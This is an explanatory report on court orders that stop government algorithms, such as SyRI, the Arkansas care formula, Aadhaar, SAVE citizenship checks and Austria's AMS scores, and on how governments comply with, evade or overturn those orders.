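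Federal judges can still give each claimant "complete relief", even if this happens to help other people. The majority gave the example of someone who sues a neighbour over loud music. The court can only help the claimant by ordering the neighbour to turn the music down, which also benefits the rest of the street.

Individual claimants can be exempted from some algorithms but not others. A benefits agency can stop using a formula for seven people and have a nurse set their hours of care instead. A facial recognition camera has to scan a face to identify it, so it cannot avoid scanning a successful claimant who walks past. A judge might then have to order the camera switched off for everyone. A similar argument could apply to Houston's teacher scores, where correcting one teacher's score could change all the others.

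Claimants can also still bring a class action. Thirteen days after the CASA ruling, a federal judge in New Hampshire provisionally approved a class of children affected by Trump's order and barred the government from applying it to any of them. But class members must have enough in common, which may be a problem if a system makes different kinds of mistakes about different people.

The court expressly left open what happens when federal judges cancel a rule instead of issuing an injunction. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires them to "hold unlawful and set aside" unlawful action by federal agencies. Courts have long read this as a power to cancel the rule itself, known as vacatur. CASA concerned a separate power to command officials, which does not come from the Act. The claimants could not have asked for vacatur of Trump's order, because the president is not an agency under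 the Act. Government lawyers have argued that "set aside" only means that a judge should ignore an unlawful rule in the case at hand, but the majority did not rule on this.

Most government software belongs to agencies, so vacatur may now be the most useful federal remedy for people who want a system stopped for everyone. Claimants obtained it in the litigation over SAVE, the citizenship-checking system. But a judge can vacate, or cancel, only a final agency action, such as a published rule or a formal decision to launch. An agency that adjusts its software every few weeks may never make a decision that clearly qualifies. Its opponents would then need an injunction, and probably a class action to make it cover everyone.

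## Do governments obey?

Kenya's government almost fully complied when it carried out the impact assessment Justice Ngaah had ordered. No copy was published, so outsiders could not judge how thorough it was.

A government that loses in court can stop the system the judge ruled on and run something similar under a different legal provision, as Dutch agencies did after the SyRI ruling. It can delay complying while it gives the same system a proper legal basis, as Arkansas did with its care-hours formula. Or it can ignore the order, as many Indian authorities did when the Supreme Court told them not to insist on Aadhaar identity numbers. Occasionally an agency cannot obey every court because their orders conflict, as happened with SAVE, the US citizenship-checking system.

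### Dutch neighbourhood projects after SyRI

The Dutch government stopped using SyRI after the ruling of February 2020 and decided that April not to appeal. But the state secretary for social affairs wanted to keep exploring risk models for social security, according to *The SyRI Victory* (Hendrickx and Wisman, 2020). Hendrickx and Wisman, who both worked for organisations that had brought the case, were optimistic. They reported that the national employment agency was reviewing its fraud systems and that many city councils were questioning local ones.

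Meanwhile, an older programme continued. Since 2003, a partnership called LSI (*Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams*, or "national steering group for intervention teams") had brought together the tax authority, benefits agencies, labour inspectorate and municipalities. In its neighbourhood projects, they chose an area, compared what they knew about suspicious addresses and investigated some of them, occasionally with home visits. According to Gemeente Utrecht's *Verdiepend onderzoek naar LSI-Overvecht* (2022), a project in Overvecht, a low-income part of Utrecht, ran from December 2019 to March 2022, ending two years after the SyRI ruling.

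Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, filed a freedom of information request asking Utrecht whether it used algorithms to predict welfare fraud, and the city replied that it did so only in Overvecht. The newsroom's *The Algorithm Addiction* describes how its reporters and the Dutch programme Argos then obtained project plans and lists of risk indicators, and found that officials had singled out dozens of low-income neighbourhoods across the country. A single mother who had a baby while on benefits could attract attention, as could someone whose partner lived abroad. Agencies also looked at debts, vehicles, bank accounts, and water and electricity use.

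The plans mentioned a risk model that the national benefits authority used to select addresses. The reporters confirmed that this was the model that had contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. When the findings came out in December 2022, the responsible minister, Carola Schouten, promised an external review.

A month later, Schouten and a colleague gave the government's full reply in a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment's *Misbruik en oneigenlijk gebruik op het gebied van belastingen, sociale zekerheid* (2023). They argued that LSI worked differently from SyRI, which had pooled the agencies' data to find suspects. In an LSI project, each agency searched its own records and uploaded a list of addresses where it suspected a breach to a folder that the other agencies could not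 open. A municipal project leader then picked out the addresses that interested at least two agencies, and officials met to discuss them. The ministers called this human work, not an automated process. A few months later, officials at the ministry complained in an internal memo, *Evaluatie LSI 2023* (2023), that the press had linked the two systems without justification.

The difference is real, but the ministers' letter makes it look smaller. In it, they confirmed that until mid-July 2020, five months after the SyRI ruling, the benefits authority had used its risk score as one factor in choosing addresses. Software had therefore helped decide which homes the officials discussed. The ministers also gave unusual water use as an example of a reason for suspicion, the indicator SyRI's forerunner had relied on. Each agency still set its own criteria, subject to a check by its own data protection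 officer.

LSI relied on Article 64 of the same act, which the Hague court had left in place. The agencies therefore probably did not breach the judgment, although much of its reasoning applied to them. Stopping the projects in court would have required a new case.

### How the neighbourhood projects ended

In November 2023 the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment told parliament that LSI would start no new neighbourhood projects until it had finished a joint data protection impact assessment. The ministry allowed projects already under way to continue, although Lighthouse Reports' *Digital profiling of Dutch low income, minority neighbourhoods spirals* (2024) describes the decision as a halt to all such projects.

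By then Lighthouse and several regional newsrooms had sent requests to 21 municipalities about various kinds of profiling. They found that Venlo had continued a project aimed at migrant workers despite criticism from its own data protection officer. Ignoring privacy laws was described in internal documents as a "political decision". Elsewhere, officials stopped the benefits of a young woman with multiple sclerosis because they believed she lived with her parents, although she was entitled to the money either way.

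The external review was more favorable to the government. The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment told parliament that the review, concluded in 2024, found that LSI had or was developing safeguards for privacy and against discrimination.

The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment dropped the neighbourhood approach in May 2025, more than five years after the SyRI ruling. The ministry (2025) explained that the partner agencies no longer supported it enough, and did not mention SyRI. The ministry's internal memo, *Nota Kamerbrief vernieuwde koers en nieuwe naam LSN* (2025), adds that neighbourhood projects had made up most of LSI's work and had drawn press attention and questions in parliament. LSI also became LSN, partly because the old name had unwelcome associations.

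### Dutch law on data sharing now

Article 64 is still the legal basis for LSN, which now plans projects around themes such as labour migration. The ministry has promised that projects involving shared data will start only once all the safeguards are in place.

The Netherlands also has a newer law on data sharing between agencies, in force since 1 March 2025. It covers four existing partnerships, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), and LSN is not one of them. Three deal with organised crime, the integrity of the financial sector and hidden assets, and the fourth deals with problems such as domestic violence that involve both care services and the police.

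Under the new law, people are notified when the organisations exchange their data, according to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine. SyRI's targets had no right to be notified. The trade union FNV, which had joined the case against SyRI, still feared that the law would lead to another benefits scandal, and the data protection authority objected to several drafts. The government can bring more partnerships under the law, so LSN could be added later, although an amendment, Staatsblad's *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), guarantees parliament a say.

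In its enforcement plan for 2026 to 2029, the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment (2026) still favours data sharing within clear legal limits, mainly to save people paperwork.

### Arkansas's emergency rule

The Arkansas Department of Human Services tried to bring back the same formula within days. The 2017 state case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, concerned public notice. In August 2015 the department had published a 242-page packet about the new care programme. The notice mentioned a 31-cent rise in the rate for 15 minutes of personal care, but not the formula (Kemp, 2017).

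On 14 May 2018, the judge in the state case, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the formula "unless or until it is properly promulgated", meaning adopted through the correct legal process. He did not base his ruling on the possible programming error that had come to light at the federal trial in 2016.

Arkansas agencies must normally give 30 days' notice and let the public comment before adopting a new rule. An agency can skip both steps if it finds an imminent peril to public health, safety or welfare, or if federal law requires it to act quickly. Legislators must approve an emergency rule, which can last no more than 120 days.

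The department chose this route on the day it lost. According to the dissent by Kemp (2019) in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood*, the department presented a panel of legislators with an emergency rule containing the same formula on 17 May, and they approved it. The next day, the department notified the court that it had complied with the order.

Griffen held a hearing on 23 May. Rose Naff, the official who had signed the justification for the emergency, testified that she knew of no facts showing an imminent peril. She also said the department would not lose federal funding for people already in the programme. Griffen called it a "manufactured emergency", blocked the rule and held the department in contempt. In June he ordered it to publish figures on its assessments and to give the claimants' lawyers the names of people it had failed to reassess. He also referred department lawyers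 to the committee that disciplines attorneys.

The department argued that the ban had created the emergency by leaving it with no other way to assess people. The federal email that ruled out a return to nurses' discretion partly supports this. But at the hearing, a deputy director knew of no request from the department to use a different assessment tool.

In April 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two. Justice Shawn Womack wrote for the majority that a court can punish someone only for breaking an order's express terms. Griffen's order required the department to adopt the rule properly, and the emergency procedure was a lawful way to do so. The legislators had accepted the department's reasons, and a judge's disagreement with them was no basis for contempt. Chief Justice Kemp replied that the department should not have used the emergency procedure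 because it had no evidence of an emergency.

The majority's reading is defensible, but a few different words in the order would have ruled it out. If Griffen had barred the formula until the department had given 30 days' notice and considered public comments, an emergency rule would clearly have broken the order.

### How the formula came back legally

While the lawyers argued about contempt, the department went through the ordinary process for adopting a rule, taking public comments and holding five hearings around the state. Disabled recipients testified that the formula had left them with too little care, and the legislators reviewing the new rule noted the testimony but approved the rule without objection, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*. The rule took effect on 1 October 2018. Griffen lifted his ban a week later, and the state Supreme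 Court then dismissed the department's appeal against the ban as moot, meaning that nothing remained to decide, as Womack (2019) explains in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

The statewide ban lasted less than five months. When it ended, almost 2,400 applicants were waiting for help and more than 2,800 recipients were overdue for their annual assessment, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The ban protected people from cuts under the formula, but new applicants had to wait because there was no fallback.

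In January 2019 the department replaced the formula with a different assessment method, which legislators had approved the month before. By April, Legal Aid of Arkansas had heard from about 30 people who had lost their place in the programme because the new method rated them as needing either too much care or too little.

Johnson and colleagues count the Arkansas formula as an algorithm that the state abandoned after a court invalidated it. They leave out the months in between, when the department used the formula again with the judge's permission. The lawsuit probably made the formula too much trouble to keep, but no court ordered its final removal.

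### India's orders on Aadhaar

Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that India's government issues to residents and links to their fingerprints and iris scans. A shop selling subsidised grain, for example, can have a computer check a customer's fingerprint against the stored record before handing over the grain. The scheme began under an executive order in January 2009, without an act of Parliament. K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired high court judge, asked the Supreme Court to stop the government from issuing the numbers.

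On 23 September 2013, while the case was pending, the court ordered that "no person should suffer for not getting the Aadhaar card", even if an authority had issued a circular making it mandatory. India TV reported that three state-owned oil companies, which sell subsidised cooking gas, asked the court to change the order.

In March 2014 the Supreme Court of India issued a more specific order, which it quotes in its later judgment, *Justice K.S.Puttaswamy(Retd) vs Union Of India* (2018). The order said that nobody eligible for a service should be denied it for lacking an Aadhaar number, and that authorities had to change their forms and circulars immediately so that they no longer required one. Targeting the forms was sensible, because a clerk who wants to obey the court may be unable to if an online form will not accept an application without a number.

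A year later the judges acknowledged that authorities were still insisting on Aadhaar. They called this a clear violation of the 2013 order and threatened to take individual officers to task (The Hindu, *Don't insist on Aadhar, warns SC*). But they declined to go into specific cases (Millennium Post, *No person should suffer for want of Aadhaar*, 2015). They also held the central government responsible for making the states comply (Moneylife, *Don't insist on Aadhaar for social benefits*).

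The World Privacy Forum's *India’s Supreme Court issues interim orders in national biometric ID card case* reports that in August 2015 the court restricted the uses of the Aadhaar number and told the government to publicise that having one was voluntary. In another interim order, Chandrachud (2017) noted the claimants' lawyers' argument that, after a further order that October, authorities could use Aadhaar for only six schemes.

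People complained to the Supreme Court of India that officials were disobeying its orders. When the court issued its August 2015 order, it already had contempt petitions from 2014 and 2015 before it. In December 2017 the 2015 petition was still on its list, along with two from 2016 and one from 2017. The magazine Moneylife, which campaigned against Aadhaar, printed a draft contempt notice in *Resisting violations of the Supreme Court Orders on Aadhaar* for readers to send to agencies.

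This evidence shows that disobedience was common enough for the court to notice, but not what share of agencies disobeyed or how many people went without a service. The law also changed in 2016, when Parliament passed an Aadhaar Act that let governments require an Aadhaar number for many benefits. An official who demanded one in 2017 therefore had a legal argument that an official in 2014 lacked, though the claimants maintained that the court's orders still applied.

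Delay made it easier for the Indian government to demand Aadhaar, because as more people got numbers, fewer could object that they didn't have one. India had issued more than 750 million numbers by March 2015 and more than 800 million by that August.

### Making an agency comply

The Arkansas Supreme Court distinguished two forms of contempt in its 2019 ruling. Civil contempt pressures someone to obey and the penalty ends when they do, while criminal contempt punishes past disobedience and the penalty remains even if they start obeying. The court classed Griffen's sanctions as criminal because the department could not end them by complying. Civil contempt is usually more useful when a system is still running. For instance, a judge could fine an agency a fixed amount for every day it kept using a banned program, though taxpayers would ultimately pay.

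Someone still has to discover the breach and bring it to court. A return hearing makes this easier by requiring the agency to come back on a fixed date and explain what it has done. Griffen's hearing, held two days after he summoned the department's lawyers, exposed the lack of evidence for the emergency. India's Supreme Court could have set a date for authorities to show that they had changed their forms. Instead, people who ran into the old forms had to file petitions and wait.

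Reporting duties provide information between hearings. Griffen made the Arkansas Department of Human Services publish how many people its nurses had assessed each month before the formula existed, which would help test its claim that it could not manage without a formula. But when the department gave figures on people it had since failed to reassess, it added that only the seven claimants had gone unassessed because of the court's 2017 order, and that others might have died, moved out of reach or lost their eligibility. An outsider could not check this from monthly totals, so the names Griffen ordered the department to hand over were more useful than the statistics.

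A monitor can go further by interviewing staff and examining individual files for the court. Idaho's special master has a broader job, but the appointment shows that judges can bring in outside help when an agency keeps missing its obligations. But monitors are expensive, and one who oversees a software ban needs enough technical knowledge to tell whether a program is really off.

### Why a banned calculation is hard to detect

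It is harder to check whether a government has obeyed a court order to stop using an algorithm than an order to close a road, because the calculation can continue on a server without any outward sign. For example, a letter awarding someone 32 hours of care looks the same whether a nurse or a formula chose the number.

Awards made after a ban can sometimes show whether staff are still using the formula. The Arkansas formula had 23 tiers, ranging from 6 to 81 hours a week, so it could produce at most 23 different awards. A nurse choosing whole numbers of hours in that range would have 76 options. If a thousand awards made after a ban still used only the 23 old values, staff were probably consulting the formula or copying it from memory. This test needs a large set of decisions, and an agency could defeat it by changing each award slightly.

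Fraud detection is harder to check because most people never see the result. An agency can also calculate a risk score internally and pass on only the address, as the Dutch benefits authority did. The other officials involved hear only a colleague's suspicion and may not know that software contributed to it, so even an honest account from them would not reveal the calculation.

Records can also disappear. In 2023 the Dutch ministers could not rule out that the tax authority had shared information about individuals from its fraud blacklist with LSI partners, and wrote that nobody could find out anymore. LSI's rules required agencies to delete personal data from a project within four weeks of its end. This protects residents' privacy but destroys evidence a court might need. A judge who bans a calculation can reduce the problem by ordering the agency to keep its access logs and program history,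 without keeping everyone's personal data.

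## Can a stopped system be switched back on?

A government can lawfully switch a stopped system back on if it persuades a higher court to suspend the order that stopped it. In June 2026 a judge cancelled the expanded version of SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a US federal system that states use to check whether registered voters are citizens, and the government switched that version off. In September, 39 days before the midterm elections, the Supreme Court suspended the judge's order and let the expanded version run again, although no appeals court had yet decided whether the judge was right.

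### Appeals and stays

The losing side can appeal, which means asking a higher court to correct the first court's mistakes, mostly about the law. An appeal can take a year or more, and the first court's order normally remains in force in the meantime. If the losing side cannot wait, it asks for a stay, which suspends the order during the appeal. It usually asks the judge who made the order first, and then the appeals court.

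US federal courts consider four questions, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026):

- Has the side asking for the stay made a strong showing that it is likely to win the appeal?
- Will it suffer irreparable harm without a stay?
- Would a stay substantially harm the other people with an interest in the case?
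- Where does the public interest lie?

An applicant with a weaker appeal has to show greater harm. When the government is a party, courts treat the last two questions as one.

The Supreme Court uses a different test. The applicant must show that four of the nine justices would probably agree to hear the case, that there is a fair prospect that a majority would reverse the ruling, and that the applicant is likely to suffer irreparable harm. The Court weighs the harm to the other side only in close cases. If the justices think the government will clearly win, they may never consider the people whom the restored system could hurt.

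### How the new SAVE checked voters

In 1986, Congress ordered the creation of SAVE so that agencies could check the immigration status of benefit applicants. For almost 40 years, officials looked up one person at a time by immigration number, and SAVE searched mainly immigration records. It could rarely confirm the citizenship of people born in the United States, because most of them have no immigration number.

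In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs SAVE, to help states check their voters. Two months later DHS connected SAVE to the records of the Social Security Administration, which issues the nine-digit numbers that Americans use for work, tax and benefits. Officials could now search by Social Security number and upload a list of people at once. The claimants estimated that the number of people whose data SAVE could reach grew from 26.5 million to more than 300 million.

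Solicitor General D. John Sauer, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, wrote in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026) that the new version confirmed the citizenship of more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens. That is about one flag for every 2,270 voters confirmed.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) described how a check worked:

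1. A state official fills in a spreadsheet with each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number, then uploads it.
2. DHS sends the data to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether the number, name and date of birth match its file. It also reports what the file says about citizenship and whether the person has died. If the official supplied only the last four digits of the number, DHS receives all nine.
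3. If the file shows a citizen, SAVE tells the state and the search ends.
4. If the file suggests a noncitizen and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches other federal systems. DHS staff may then review the records by hand.
5. If no immigration number is available, the automated search ends and SAVE asks the state to supply one.

States probably don't have most voters' immigration numbers, so at the last step voters often have to prove their citizenship themselves. DHS tells officials to ask for proof whenever SAVE fails to confirm a voter's citizenship. An official may then cancel the registration of a voter who does not provide it.

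### Why outdated records flag citizens

If someone moved to the United States to work and got a Social Security number in 2010, the Social Security Administration recorded them as a noncitizen. If they became a citizen in 2018, they have no duty to report the change until they need a replacement card or claim a Social Security benefit, which may be decades later. A search in 2026 can therefore still show them as a noncitizen. If the file also contains their immigration number, the further searches may find the grant of citizenship. Otherwise SAVE cannot confirm that they are a citizen.

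In 2006, an internal audit estimated that the agency's file wrongly listed about 3.3 million citizens as noncitizens because they had naturalised after getting their numbers. The government did not dispute that such errors probably remain. One voter in Virginia tried and failed to correct the record before the November 2025 elections.

The agency warned that its citizenship data, though suited to its own programmes, might be out of date for other uses. Internal DHS documents from July and September 2025 also included warnings of "incomplete or false results".

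Nobody outside the government knows how many of the 28,635 flagged voters were citizens. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that the claimants complained that the government had not released an error rate. In Texas, SAVE flagged only 2,724 of 18 million voters, or about one in 6,600, but a citizen who naturalized as an adult is much more likely to be flagged than one born in the country.

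### The interim order that the judge refused

The League of Women Voters, a group that registers and informs voters, sued in September 2025 with the Electronic Privacy Information Center and several individuals. They asked Judge Sparkle Sooknanan to restore the old version of SAVE until she decided the case. After a hearing on 28 October, they dropped their requests for a preliminary injunction and a provisional class, but still asked her to suspend the overhaul under the Administrative Procedure Act.

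The Privacy Act of 1974 requires a federal agency to publish a notice at least 30 days before it uses people's records in a new way, and to let the public comment. DHS had published such notices for earlier changes to SAVE, but it launched this overhaul without one. In an internal analysis, DHS itself described the overhaul as "not in compliance" with the Act. It published a notice inviting comments three days after the hearing, when the overhauled system had been running for more than five months. The Social Security Administration did the same on 12 November.

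On 17 November Sooknanan refused the interim order. She was "troubled" by the changes and doubted that they were lawful, but the claimants had not shown that they would suffer harm that a final judgment could not repair (*League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

States kept running their voter lists through SAVE over the next seven months. Texas officials made several League members prove their citizenship and cancelled some of their registrations. Because the system had stayed in use, the claimants could now show actual harm. Claimants will have the same difficulty showing harm early with any system that makes rare mistakes, since few people can prove in advance that it will get their own case wrong.

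### The ruling of June 2026

Sooknanan gave final judgment for the claimants on 22 June 2026. She ruled that Congress had not authorized DHS to build the new system and that DHS had acted arbitrarily. She also found violations of the Privacy Act and a confidentiality rule in the Social Security Act. She vacated the modified system and the two notices that described it. This remedy could apply in every state, even though *Trump v. CASA* had ended most universal injunctions.

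The government immediately disabled the new functions and left the old SAVE running. Sauer later complained that DHS had to maintain both versions at substantial cost. Keeping the new one in working order presumably made it easier to restore.

### One court forbids what another requires

Florida had sued DHS in 2024 for the opposite reason, saying the old SAVE was too limited to answer most of its questions. Iowa, Indiana and Ohio joined the suit. DHS settled with the four states in late November 2025, shortly after Sooknanan refused the interim order, and promised to let them search by Social Security number and make bulk uploads. A federal court in Florida approved the settlement on 1 December and kept the power to enforce it, which made it a kind of consent decree, an agreement a court can enforce as its own order.

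After Sooknanan cancelled the new system, the four states asked the Florida court to enforce their deal. On 7 July 2026 the court ordered DHS to restore both functions for them. DHS did so but kept the functions off for everyone else. The League joined the Florida case to appeal and asked Sooknanan to enforce her own order. She put off that decision until the Florida appeal was over.

The appeals court in Washington pointed out that DHS had entered the settlement voluntarily while the League's lawsuit was pending. That does not show that DHS settled to protect the new SAVE, because the four states had a genuine dispute that began before the League's. But an agency that fears losing in one court could settle with a friendly opponent in another, promise to keep its software running, and then argue that it cannot obey both orders.

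### Two courts refuse a stay

On 8 July, Sooknanan refused to suspend her ruling. The government had made two new arguments about the Social Security Act. The Act's confidentiality rule covers records that officials obtain or maintain under laws passed since 1 October 1990, and the government now said its records came from older laws. It also said that SAVE told states only about citizenship and deaths, which did not disclose anyone's Social Security number. Sooknanan held that the government had forfeited these arguments by leaving them out of months of written submissions. She invited it to file a motion asking her to excuse the omission, but it went straight to the appeals court.

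That court took almost two months to decide. On 4 September, in the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), two of the three judges refused a stay. They would not grant exceptional relief based on arguments that the government could have made earlier, and they found those arguments unconvincing so far. The Social Security Administration adds new entries to people's records over time, and the government had not shown which law each entry came from. Whenever a state supplied four matching digits of a Social Security number, DHS also learned the other five.

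The majority doubted that the halt did much harm while the appeal continued. States could still use the old version of SAVE, as they had for years. Federal law also bars them from "systematically" removing ineligible voters in the 90 days before a federal election. In 2025 the government had called this rule "fatal" to the claimants' case for urgent relief, but it was now seeking urgent relief itself with the election less than 90 days away.

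Judge Gregory Katsas dissented and would have granted the stay. He traced the Social Security records to laws of 1935 and 1972, well before the 1990 cut-off, and thought DHS gave states nothing confidential. In his view, the late notices had also fixed the Privacy Act problem, so a past failure to consult could not justify banning the system in future. He would have excused the forfeiture because the states relied on SAVE and should not suffer for the federal government's mistakes in court. He also wanted to end the conflict with the Florida order, which left DHS unable to obey both courts.

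Katsas considered the harm to voters slight. He wrote that people with outdated records would keep the right to vote but would have to show proof of citizenship. That is a fair description for voters who receive the letter and have the papers at hand, but it is less convincing for those whose registrations Texas had already cancelled.

He also objected that the order stopped bulk searches that did not use Social Security numbers. A state could upload a list of immigration numbers without involving Social Security records, so a narrower order might have left that function on. But the government had not argued that the order was too broad.

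### The Supreme Court restores the system

The government applied to the Supreme Court for a stay on 8 September, and the court granted it by six votes to three on 25 September. In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the majority first accepted that the League probably had standing. The government had argued that any harm came from the states, since SAVE itself never removes a voter. The majority pointed to a League member in Louisiana whose Social Security record still listed her as a noncitizen. She would probably have had to provide more proof of citizenship, which the majority considered enough harm for standing. This part of the ruling may help people challenge other systems that only advise the officials who make the decisions.

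But the majority thought the League's claims would probably fail because of a 1996 immigration law. One part requires DHS to answer states that ask about someone's citizenship. Other parts bar any official or agency from restricting the exchange of such information with DHS, "notwithstanding" any other law. The majority concluded that Congress had probably overridden the privacy rules.

The appeals court had read the duty to answer more narrowly. It reasoned that DHS could reply to states without using confidential records, and that Congress knew how to authorise Social Security matching because it had expressly done so elsewhere in the same 1996 legislation, to check whether people may work. In her dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued that the 1996 law stops officials from blocking the exchange of information but does not displace other laws that forbid it. The majority called this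 distinction "illusory". The government had relied on the 1996 law from the start, so its late arguments no longer mattered.

On harm, the majority reasoned that DHS had a duty to answer the states and that the order kept it from using the program it considered best for the task. The majority added that states could lawfully make individual checks even within 90 days of an election. Jackson replied that the majority had weighed only the government's harm, which she compared to expecting a seesaw to work with weight on one side (Stella, 2026, *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database*). The criticism is fair, but the court's test allows the majority to weigh only that harm when it does not think the case is close.

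The courts treated the two sides' harms differently. In November 2025 the claimants lost because a final judgment could still repair any harm the system did to them. In September 2026 the government won partly because it would otherwise have been unable to run its preferred program during an appeal. Courts often accept that blocking a government policy is irreparable harm in itself, but voters have to show how they will be harmed personally. As a result, it may be easier for a government to get a system switched back on than for claimants to get one switched off.

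Jackson expected the stay to have little effect before the midterms, because states could make only individual removals. *Expert warns Supreme Court's new ruling to be more harmful* (Rozsa, 2026) reports that Marc Elias, a lawyer who represented Democratic candidates in the case, was less confident that Republican officials would respect that limit. The Republican National Committee is also disputing the limit itself in a separate case, which the Supreme Court is due to hear in December 2026. It argues that Arizona may cancel the registrations of people it considers noncitizens during the 90 days.

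According to the Supreme Court's docket, the stay lasts until the appeals court decides the case and the justices deal with any further appeal. DHS could still lose, and would then have to switch off SAVE's new functions again.

### Austria's jobseeker scores

An Austrian court reversed a regulator's ban on a program that the public employment service, AMS, had developed to predict whether jobseekers would find work. The program used facts such as age, sex, education, health and past jobs. It put people with at least a 66% chance of three months' work within seven months in the top group, and those with less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years in the bottom group. AMS planned to concentrate its expensive training on everyone in between. A published version of the model lowered women's scores, and counted caring duties against women but not men.

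In August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited the program from the start of 2021 unless AMS had a proper legal basis for it. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. It held that existing law gave AMS that basis and that AMS staff, not the program, made the final decisions.

In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment too and sent the case back. Two weeks earlier, the European Court of Justice had ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving it relies on it heavily. The lower court therefore had to consider how much the scores would influence staff in practice.

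AMS did not introduce the scores nationally during the three years when it had a judgment in its favour. The 2020 ruling removed a legal obstacle, but the agency still had to decide whether to use a system it might have to withdraw again. Because it held back, the second reversal disrupted very little.

### The ban on Anthropic's models

In February 2026 President Trump ordered the next halt, telling federal agencies to stop using models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The Defense Department also labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

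On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended these measures. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She delayed her order for a week so that the government could seek a stay. The order allowed agencies to use Claude again but did not require them to, so the Defense Department could still choose another supplier.

In April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain designation that the Defense Department had made under a different law. Anthropic therefore remained excluded from the department's contracts, while other agencies could return to its models. As with SAVE, the software was available to only some public bodies because two courts had ruled on different parts of one dispute.

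### When to restore a system before the appeal ends

A wrongful halt also hurts people. When a Kenyan judge froze the Maisha Namba identity scheme, applicants could not get identity cards. The order against SAVE slowed checks for commercial driving licences and housing programmes, and Sauer warned that gaps in federal records might help people obtain benefits fraudulently. A single judge stopped a system that 26 states had used for voter checks. If that judge turns out to be wrong, the states cannot recover the lost time, so there has to be a quick way to correct the mistake.

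But the courts that grant stays work quickly and with less preparation than the judge they are overruling. Sooknanan spent months on the SAVE case and read hundreds of pages of argument, while the Supreme Court restored the system 17 days after the government applied. A restored system can also do damage that no later judgment can repair. A voter who learns on election day that officials have cancelled her registration may win her case the following year, but she will still have missed the election.

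One way to compare these risks is to multiply each harm by the chance that it turns out to be unjustified. Let *p* be the probability that the government wins its appeal, *H* the harm of leaving a lawful system off, and *R* the harm of running an unlawful one. A court should then restore the system when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *R*

If the two harms are equal, the government needs a better than 50% chance of winning. If running an unlawful system would do three times as much harm as the halt, it needs a better than 75% chance. Judges cannot measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows why a court should not leave out *R*. Even a government with an 80% chance of winning should have to wait if the system could do more than four times as much harm as the halt.

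In the SAVE case, waiting did less harm because states could still use the old version to look people up one at a time. The approaching election increased the possible harm of both waiting and running the new system. The harm of running it was hard to estimate without an error rate, which only the government could have supplied. A court could reasonably ask for an error rate before it agrees to switch a system back on.

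Judges can also restore part of a system. The Supreme Court was concerned that states could not make individual checks before the midterms, and it could have addressed that with a stay limited to those checks. It could also have let DHS resume bulk searches on condition that staff looked for naturalisation records by name and date of birth before telling a state that they could not confirm someone's citizenship. The published flags suggest a workload of about 2,200 searches a month, averaged over the 13 months the system ran. The real workload could be much larger, because that count may leave out voters for whom SAVE only asked for more information. DHS would be in a good position to give the court a fuller count.

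## How often is it a court that ends a system?

After Judge Sooknanan's ruling, courts decided whether the new version of SAVE could run. In most of the cases researchers have collected, the public body made that decision itself, sometimes while facing a lawsuit and sometimes for unrelated reasons. The British government dropped two systems in August 2020: a tool that sorted visa applications and, two weeks later, a model that had set exam grades. Both faced legal action, but no judge ruled on either.

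### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Between February and September 2020, Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a research group, looked for automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. They asked experts in those countries for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites. They found 61 systems and listed the factors that seemed to have contributed to each decision, in many cases more than one.

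| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| Officials' doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials' concerns about privacy or fairness | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

The figure for legal action overstates the role of courts, because in nine of the 19 cases a city council passed a law against facial recognition or predictive policing. The researchers separately counted ten legal challenges, about 16% of the 61 systems, and classed eight of them as successful.

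Some of those successes did not stop anything. Indiana won damages from IBM, but the governor had already cancelled the company's $1.3 billion contract to automate welfare applications. According to the researchers' summaries, court rulings ended about seven systems, but public bodies had dropped two of these, Houston's teacher scores and Robodebt, before the rulings. The other five, roughly one in twelve of the systems on the list, are SyRI; a Michigan program that cut off food aid to people it matched with arrest warrants; facial recognition at two French high schools; a Polish scoring system for unemployed people; and number plate recognition by Slovenian police.

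Many of the 61 systems never affected anyone, because officials banned them in advance or abandoned them during development or testing. Only 31 were in regular use, and 18 of those ended after a government review or a legal challenge, which suggests that officials are less likely to drop a running system without outside pressure. The researchers did not say how many of the 18 involved a court.

Officials can also act on problems that a judge would ignore. Sweden switched off a system used to police unemployment benefits after a review found that 10% to 15% of its decisions were wrong. Bristol's council stopped using software that rated the risk of benefit claims because it had not saved staff much work. Wasting a council's money is not usually unlawful, so a claimant could not have won on that ground.

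### Campaigns and institutional responses

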